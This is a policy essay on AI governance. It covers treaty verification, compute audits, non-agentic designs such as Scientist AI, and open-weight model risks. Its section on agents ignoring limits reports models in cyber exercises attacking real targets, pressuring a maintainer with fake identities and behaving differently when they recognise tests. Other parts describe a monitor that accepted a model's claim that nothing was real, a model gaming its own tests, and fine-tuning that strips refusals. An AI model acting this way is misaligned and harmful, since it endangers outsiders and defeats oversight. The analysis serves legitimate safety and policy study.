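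MIRI's *International Agreement* allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspected secret sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. However, the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so while the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness because each would mainly want to inspect the other.

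### What the chips are doing

A register shows where chips are, but not whether their owner is training a forbidden model or running a finished one to answer customers' questions. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections, or measure a site's power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some declared jobs to check whether the owner described them correctly.

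*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides could check it later. The device exists only as an outline design. It would provide evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the rules allowed it.

MIRI's drafters expect secure monitoring systems on the chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the sites, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, but it would cut off everyone who depends on the models running there.

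Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments could check compliance without waiting for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. The companies already keep most of these records, so inspectors could start quickly and check detailed rules, such as a ban on fully automated research. The main drawback is that each country would see the other's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that both governments can already steal much of this information. This is only a partial answer, because theft is slower and less complete than open access, and the United States would lose more while its companies were ahead. The plan still relies on chip records, satellites and electricity data to find undeclared projects.

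### Checking a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on research into better AI methods. Many discoveries need very few chips. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips to find out which ideas were useful.

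Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, collected possible ways to check compliance from historical precedents, related fields and knowledge of how AI research works, and kept the 28 most promising. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking how declared chips are used and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranked the methods within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, so the ranking is one specialist's opinion and does not show how often any method would catch a violation.

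Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most in finding secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers asylum and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks of code and AI model activity, which would alert a human inspector only when they found a possible violation.

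Scher also thinks reviewing the code for training runs on registered chips would be especially valuable. Researchers working in secret might discover a better method on a few chips and then want to use it in a large data centre. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have reason to suspect forbidden research. The reviews would make such a discovery much less useful, though they would not prevent it.

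Automating AI research would weaken several of these methods. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, and any of the experts might report it. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips and a capable model, so a handful of people could run it. Monitoring would become easier in one respect, because constantly watching an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly watching a person. But inspectors can watch only the systems they know about. Supporters of a research ban therefore have a reason to seek one before AI can do most of the research, which companies have already begun to automate.

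### Auditing how companies use compute

A research compute cap requires different evidence, because a company may own its chips legally and still use too many of them for research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. An inspector who looked only at final runs would therefore miss most of the research compute.

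*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs audited accounts of how companies use their compute. Enforcing a waiting period, for example, requires an auditor to confirm that no internal job uses the new model. Even a rule that only requires safeguards depends on knowing that the company isn't running other chips without them.

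Larsen and Dean propose that the company log who started each research job, what kind of chip it ran on and for how long, and what code and data it used. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI systems and people would separate capability research from everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen.

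Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to mislead them. The estimate comes from analysing the method, so a trial at a real company would be valuable.

An error of that size matters more under a strict cap. If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap might use 21 per cent, or 1.4 times the legal amount. With total compute doubling every six months, the extra compute would shorten a delay of about 13 months by about three months. Under a 5 per cent cap, the same error could more than double the company's research compute. With an error that large, auditors could not enforce the limit of less than 0.1 per cent in Gan's race model.

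Companies and auditors would also have to agree on what counts as capability research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors a definition that counts some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but the company would then gain nothing by moving compute to safety research or to serving customers.

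Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first account of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and check such figures. This access matters because published claims rarely come with enough evidence to check them. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims by 12 AI developers and found that only 21 per cent were directly verifiable from the information released with them.

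Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably used outside the leading developers, so audits of those developers would leave out most of the world's AI chips. Auditors would also need chip records to confirm that a company had declared all the compute it used.

### Better algorithms, scattered chips and smuggling

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that rate held, a dangerous capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today, ten times the limit in their agreement, would fall below the limit in just over two years.

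| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s needed to train in 30 days | Status under MIRI's limits if they never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,900 | Illegal |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,300 | Illegal |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 430 | Illegal |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 140 | Legal with approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 | Legal with approval, on a cluster too small to need registration |
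| 7 | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 | Legal without approval |

The limit stops covering this capability after a little over two years. The treaty's staff could lower the limit by two-thirds each year, but they would soon have to look for clusters that nobody knows how to find, and ordinary research would need permission more often. A single discovery could also use up much of the safety margin. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of normal progress would.

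The best argument for restricting research as well as compute is that slower research would make a compute limit last longer. If a research ban slowed progress so that the compute needed fell by only a sixth each year, the limit would cover the capability for almost 13 years. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort going into it to 1–10 per cent of its former level, but calls the estimate speculative.

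New training methods also let developers spread the work over many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training in which many people contribute computers and nobody controls the whole run. Some recent methods reduce communication between copies of a model by a factor of 500. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, although these models performed worse than others of similar size.

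Distributed training makes each site smaller and harder to notice, but inspectors can still question the organisation in charge. Full decentralisation, which had not been achieved by 2025, could leave them with nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop a run. Both kinds of training make slow connections a less reliable sign that a site is not training a model, and make it easier to split a large run into parts that each stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect such splitting, but Kryś and colleagues warn that it would be difficult unless the companies shared information. Neither kind of training reduces the total compute a model needs, so controls on chips would remain useful.

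Inspectors would also have to find smuggled chips. MIRI's drafters estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three hours. The smuggled chips may be scattered among many small buyers, but American officials who could not find them might still assume that China was cheating.

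### The cost of watching researchers

Some of the checks in Scher's catalogue would be very intrusive. Researchers might have to install monitoring software, work in secure offices without personal devices, take lie-detector tests and submit their papers for review before publication. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Honest officials could also do harm by delaying useful papers because they could not tell what the results might lead to.

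MIRI's drafters reply that few people can advance frontier AI. They counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models and estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Scher thinks the relevant group is probably in the tens of thousands. A small group makes monitoring more practical and limits how many people lose privacy, but its size depends on how broadly governments define it. The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. If AI systems could supply the expertise these people lack, many more of them could break the rules.

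Screening even a small group of researchers could produce many false accusations. Suppose governments screened 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 were breaking the rules, with a test that caught 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag 18 violators and 999 innocent people. Scher suggests that unreliable signals could prompt further investigation, but an investigation can damage a career even if it finds nothing.

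The drafters accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because it might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is good if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less convincing if the alternative is a cap on research compute, which auditors could check mainly from a few companies' records, without monitoring academics. A government worried about both dangers could begin with chip records, company audits and whistleblower protection. It could then limit research bans to the few subjects that would make those checks useless, such as methods for training powerful models outside monitored data centres.

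## Whether safer designs have been shown to work

Even a well-audited rule requiring safe designs makes sense only if controllable designs exist, regulators can recognise them, and they are useful enough for companies to build. Most proposed designs limit agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting on its own.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

Karnofsky (2012) criticised the organisation now called MIRI in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, partly for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise (quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

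*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of two kinds of AI system. Both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool describes it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, and a person decides what to do. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering and its best plan were to kill everyone, the user could read the plan and reject it. Question-answering systems, which researchers often call oracles, rely on the same safeguard.

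That safeguard fails when the user cannot see what is wrong with a plan. A driver can check a route on a map, but a biologist cannot tell what a long genetic sequence will do just by reading it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* treats Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle, and a planner that searches for the most effective plan can find a harmful one even if it cannot carry it out. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan would often use the AI itself, because the AI may be its owner's most capable resource. A tool could therefore recommend that its owner give it more control even if it doesn't want control.

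The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in the market, partly because agents don't have to wait for a person. If a task takes 1,000 steps and someone needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone take more than eight hours. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can learn from the results of their own actions and learn how to learn.

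Language models support only part of this argument. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written, which does not require acting in the world. But developers then trained them to carry out tasks, and customers bought these versions. Turning a tool into an agent also takes little work. A short program can give the model a goal, carry out the step it generates, and feed back the result to get the next step. A safe-design rule would therefore have to cover the whole product, including any software that a customer adds later.

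*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that good planning tools would make agents more dangerous when they arrived, since the agents could use them. If a ban on agents left these tools unrestricted, each violation could therefore do more harm, although people would have benefited from the tools in the meantime.

### Narrow services and forbidden combinations

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described comprehensive AI services, another alternative to a single all-purpose agent. Many systems would each do a limited job with limited time and resources. To develop a medicine, for example, one service might design molecules, another predict which were toxic and a third plan the laboratory tests. Several services would share the work of building new ones, so AI research could speed up without any one system improving itself.

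Much of today's AI already works like this. Systems that predict protein shapes or look for tumours in X-rays are useful without being general or having goals outside their task. Their usefulness does not show that a collection of narrow systems could do everything a general agent does. Drexler also did not think services would make agents harmless. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important.

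A company could also connect enough services to produce something that behaves like an agent. Inspectors would have to check the connections as well as the services themselves, including whether one service can start another without a person's approval.

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes preventing AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. Developers could still build systems that are strong in one or two of these respects, with stricter requirements for two than for one. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but can only drive, while a chatbot with expert knowledge is general and intelligent but responds only when prompted. Only a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence could replace people across most of their work, and Aguirre thinks it would also be the hardest to control.

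This would leave many profitable products legal, a considerable advantage over a ban on frontier training. But all three properties come in degrees, and companies have been increasing them together. The cybersecurity agents in Anthropic's incidents, described below, were general-purpose models that worked for between 10 and 34 hours without a person directing them. A strict version of Aguirre's rule might therefore force companies to remove abilities from products they already sell. A loose version would have to set a limit on autonomy, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

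### A scientist without goals

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a powerful non-agentic system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

LawZero divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It wants to increase intelligence while restricting the other two. In its proposed Scientist AI, a generator would produce ideas and a separate estimator would judge them neutrally. The generator could then be imaginative without users having to trust whatever it produced.

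Two features of the training are supposed to prevent the system from developing goals. The first, contextualisation, separates facts from people's statements about them. If a company advertises a drug as safe, the training data would record that the company made this claim, and the system would have to estimate separately whether it is true. Ordinary language models learn to imitate such statements, including persuasive or dishonest ones.

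The second feature is consequence invariance, meaning that training gives the system no feedback about what its answers cause. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, customers read the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the developer rewarded the system for being right, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Under consequence invariance, it would get no such reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the prediction.

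Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for a Scientist AI: doing scientific research, acting as a guardrail for agents, and helping people build even smarter AI systems safely. Because of the last use, a non-agentic design does not limit how fast AI progresses. If a Scientist AI were good at AI research, a government might still want a cap or a waiting period to give society time to adapt.

As a guardrail, the system would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has produced a formal safety case for such a guardrail. The threshold would have to be very low, because small risks accumulate. If an agent took 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would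 be almost 10 per cent. The guardrail would also have to estimate such small probabilities accurately for actions unlike any in its training data, and recognise a harmful plan that an agent had split into harmless-looking steps.

The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. In July, LawZero (2026) said it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of the system. The organisation has published an experiment, but on ordinary Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, by blocking some of the signals or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or how. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance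 apart.

This matters because developers sometimes block signals during training and add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell the two apart might be able to tell whether it is still in training, and could then behave well only during training. The experiment does not show that any model does this. It gives a reason to want a design with no motive to deceive its developers, but it provides no evidence that the Scientist AI is such a design.

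### Forbidding long-term planners

Bengio also contributed to *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which argues that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are systems designed to prefer one plan over another because it is more likely to achieve a goal over a long period. They include agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a system for good results, if those rewards depend on what happens far in the future. A system that only imitates people would not count.

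People might switch such an agent off, change its goal or stop rewarding it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent would therefore get more reward if it took control of whatever produces the reward and prevented people from interfering. They do not think tests can rule this out, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Researchers might learn more from a test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, but such a test would be dangerous if the agent escaped. If no test can show that an agent is safe, a licensing system that depends on tests should not approve it.

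They would identify the agents mainly by the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report on models that could be turned into one. That avoids testing for dangerous abilities, but the government would still have to define "sufficiently capable" and "long-term". The theory is also about agents that are very good at maximising reward. Today's models combine imitation of human text with reinforcement learning and often pursue their rewards inconsistently, so it is uncertain how soon the argument will apply to them.

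Some experimental evidence suggests that developers can discourage long-term scheming without giving up agents altogether. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded an AI system for each step according to how promising an overseer considered it at the time, with no credit for what the step led to later. In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. It learned to write tests that were too easy, so that its own code would pass, when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with the new method.

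The researchers found similar results in two other environments, but all three were simple. With this method, an overseer may also fail to reward a good strategy if they don't understand why it is good. Still, instead of banning long-term planners, a regulator could take the less drastic step of limiting how far into the future companies can count an action's results toward its reward. Inspectors could check this in the training code.

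### What a proof can guarantee

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees instead of tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model that predicts how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification. Some versions would require only a proven limit on the probability of harm. Regulators could check the proof without trusting the company, which makes this approach attractive for licensing.

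Methods for proving properties of ordinary software have improved a lot recently. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open*, 2026). This kind of work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that people had long missed.

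The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Such testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They do not show that the libraries give correct answers, or that a program using them in another way is secure.

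A guarantee about a trained model would be much harder to produce, even with the same tools. Programmers usually write each part of ordinary software for a purpose that a proof can refer to, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Someone could prove that the program running a model never crashes, but the model could still give instructions for making a weapon.

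Researchers have proved a few simple properties of small neural networks, such as that a slight change to a picture will not alter how the network labels it. One common method calculates the range of values each part of the network could produce, but the ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. For example, subtracting a number between 0 and 1 from itself always gives 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. A large model has so many connected calculations that such errors can make the result useless. Better methods reduce the errors but need more computing power.

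The specification is an even greater obstacle, because "does not harm anyone" lacks the exact meaning that "does not crash" has. A proof that an AI system will not start an epidemic would also need a sufficiently accurate model of biology and human behaviour, and a mistake in that model could make the proof worthless. The guaranteed-safe approach is therefore most promising where the surroundings are simple and people can state the danger precisely, as with a controller that must keep a machine below a certain temperature.

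Proofs could help sooner with the software around a model. Developers could prove that a container blocks all unauthorised network connections, or that a program will not carry out certain commands without a person's approval. A proof about the container's code would not protect against configuration mistakes, such as putting the whole internet on the list of permitted connections.

### When agents ignore the limits

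Companies currently combine training, instructions and controlled settings to keep agents within bounds. Two investigations in 2026 showed how unreliable this can be. Neither tested a Scientist AI or any other design meant to lack goals, so their results are evidence against treating well-instructed agents as a safe design, but not against those alternatives.

The first concerned tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in a simulated network, using seven models. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's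 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual because some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to solve as intended, and nobody had told the models not to target outsiders. To test whether clear instructions would have prevented the problem, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for the institute, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued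 the attack in every run they observed. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually replied that the attack would harm a real person.

The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction helped a great deal, but not nearly enough for a dangerous system. If the true rate were 12 per cent, an agent that faced ten such situations would attack at least once about 72 per cent of the time. The rate is uncertain because 25 runs is a small sample. An instruction from the user might also have worked better than one in a summary.

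The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Two others did so in 7 or 8 per cent, and the other four in 1 per cent or less. Three of those four were Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this apparently rapid progress meant that the newer Anthropic models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test of their behaviour. The possibility of a test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in its successors' runs. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks may not show what it would do on the real internet. These findings show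 that the difficulty with tests already affects regulators' evidence, though they do not prove Cohen and colleagues' theory about long-term planners.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

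Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers replayed the incident, it stopped only if they gave it unambiguous evidence that the surroundings were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that the attack was not allowed. A third model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when researchers reran the incident.

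Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would also have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. That is evidence for restrictions on what an agent can reach, which do not depend on the agent's judgement, although a company still has to notice when they fail.

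Microsoft is trying to train similar priorities into its models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, describes a draft published in September that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept being shut down, and fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. This would address what went wrong in the cybersecurity exercises. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft also sets rules about behaviour, so regulators would face the same difficulty in testing whether a model had really learned them.

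### Does demand for agents defeat the rule?

The argument that people will choose agents anyway is partly right. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because customers want them and building them makes business sense. It also argues that training AIs to solve harder problems tends to make them more like agents, even if developers would prefer docile tools. If that is true, a company could break a safe-design rule unintentionally, and a regulator would have to keep checking models as their abilities improved.

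But commercial demand for agents is also the main reason to legislate. If customers and investors preferred the safer design, companies would build it without a law. The race models give a similar reason for regulation. A binding rule could let a company sell a slower, safer product without losing customers to domestic competitors. It would not protect the company from foreign competitors unless their governments adopted the rule too or its own government restricted imports.

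How much people would lose depends on how strict the rule is. In the earlier example, approving all 1,000 steps took more than eight hours. If only 20 steps could do serious damage, approving just those would take ten minutes. Such a rule might preserve much of the economic advantage of agents. But it would require a reliable way to identify the 20 steps, which LawZero intends its guardrail to do, and people would have to read what they were approving.

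A better objection is that nobody has shown that a non-agentic system can match the best agents. A strict safe-design rule adopted today would therefore work much like a ban on the most capable agents, leaving narrow tools and question-answering systems legal. People who think those agents are likely to escape human control could accept that loss, but anyone who supports the rule because they expect it to keep nearly all the benefits of AI without the danger has much less evidence to rely on.

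Given what researchers can currently measure, a legislature would do better to start with limits that inspectors can check from outside, such as how long an agent may run unsupervised, which networks and accounts it can use, and whether it can start other agents. It could later exempt designs that have been shown to work. For example, LawZero could train a Scientist AI and an ordinary agent with the same data and compute, then have independent researchers compare them on difficult scientific problems and check whether either distorted its answers when the effects of those answers could benefit it. If the Scientist AI did almost as well and did not distort its answers, the commercial case against a safe-design rule would be much weaker. If it did much worse, legislators would know how much capability the rule would require people to give up.

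## What released model weights show about broad access

Limits on an agent's actions work only while someone responsible controls the computers it runs on. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Developers have now published the weights of many capable models, so there is evidence to test the arguments for and against broad access.

### What a downloader can change

A developer can stop offering weights for download but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that an open model's developer normally cannot see how people use it, whereas a closed model's developer can block a user who does harm. Licence terms are a weak substitute for this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were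 used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

Anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own records, but the same method can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model almost completely stopped refusing and kept its other abilities. Some models need little or no such training to comply with dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyberattack and risky biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

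Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that a developer who later fixes a fault cannot make anyone install the new version. It adds that the largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise, so mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. That protection is temporary. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

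### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the gap has not steadily narrowed.

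The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's cyber index showed that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, the previous version, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for leading open-weight models during most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

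The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles new work. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. For both reasons, the real gap is probably longer than three months.

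### What a few months are worth

If a government lets only licensed developers hold a dangerous capability, the licence protects people only until an open model has the same capability, because anyone can then have it. AISI calls the time before open models catch up preparation time for defenders.

If the capability is finding software flaws, defenders can use the licensed model to find and fix them first. The table shows how many flaws are left when the open model arrives, assuming defenders fix 30 per cent of the remaining flaws each month.

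| Gap | Defenders start at once | Defenders wait two months for access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% | 70% |
| 6.5 months | 10% | 20% |

The 30 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a licensing law should specify how soon defenders get access. Defenders also have to get their fixes installed, because a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and updating people's computers.

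Biological threats are harder to defend against because some defences take years to build. If a country needed five years to improve the air filters in its public buildings, a six-month gap would leave time for only a tenth of the work. A licence would then be of little use unless the government could also delay the open model.

A licensing requirement could even let an open model come out before a closed one with the same abilities. If open models were three months behind and a regulator took four months to approve the closed model, the open one would come out a month earlier. But the delay would also slow open developers if they relied on distilling the closed model.

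An American law against publishing weights would also have barely changed the general gap in December 2026. It would have removed Ergo, but Kimi would still have been 93 days behind. If China alone had banned publication, the gap would have been 177 days. A restriction on open weights therefore needs China's participation, as a ban on frontier training does. Western security agencies are already preparing for a restriction on open weights to fail. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

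Past gaps between open and closed models may not last. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen in any models, both of them closed. It says its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers could publish weights more safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary data, and the others from data without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, which made up about 8 per cent of the total. In one version they removed all of these, and in another they put the harmless ones back for the last stage of training, using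 a small AI classifier to identify them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous subjects and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, which developers add after training.

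The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can do this could easily continue for longer. They think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That is affordable for a state but not for many criminals.

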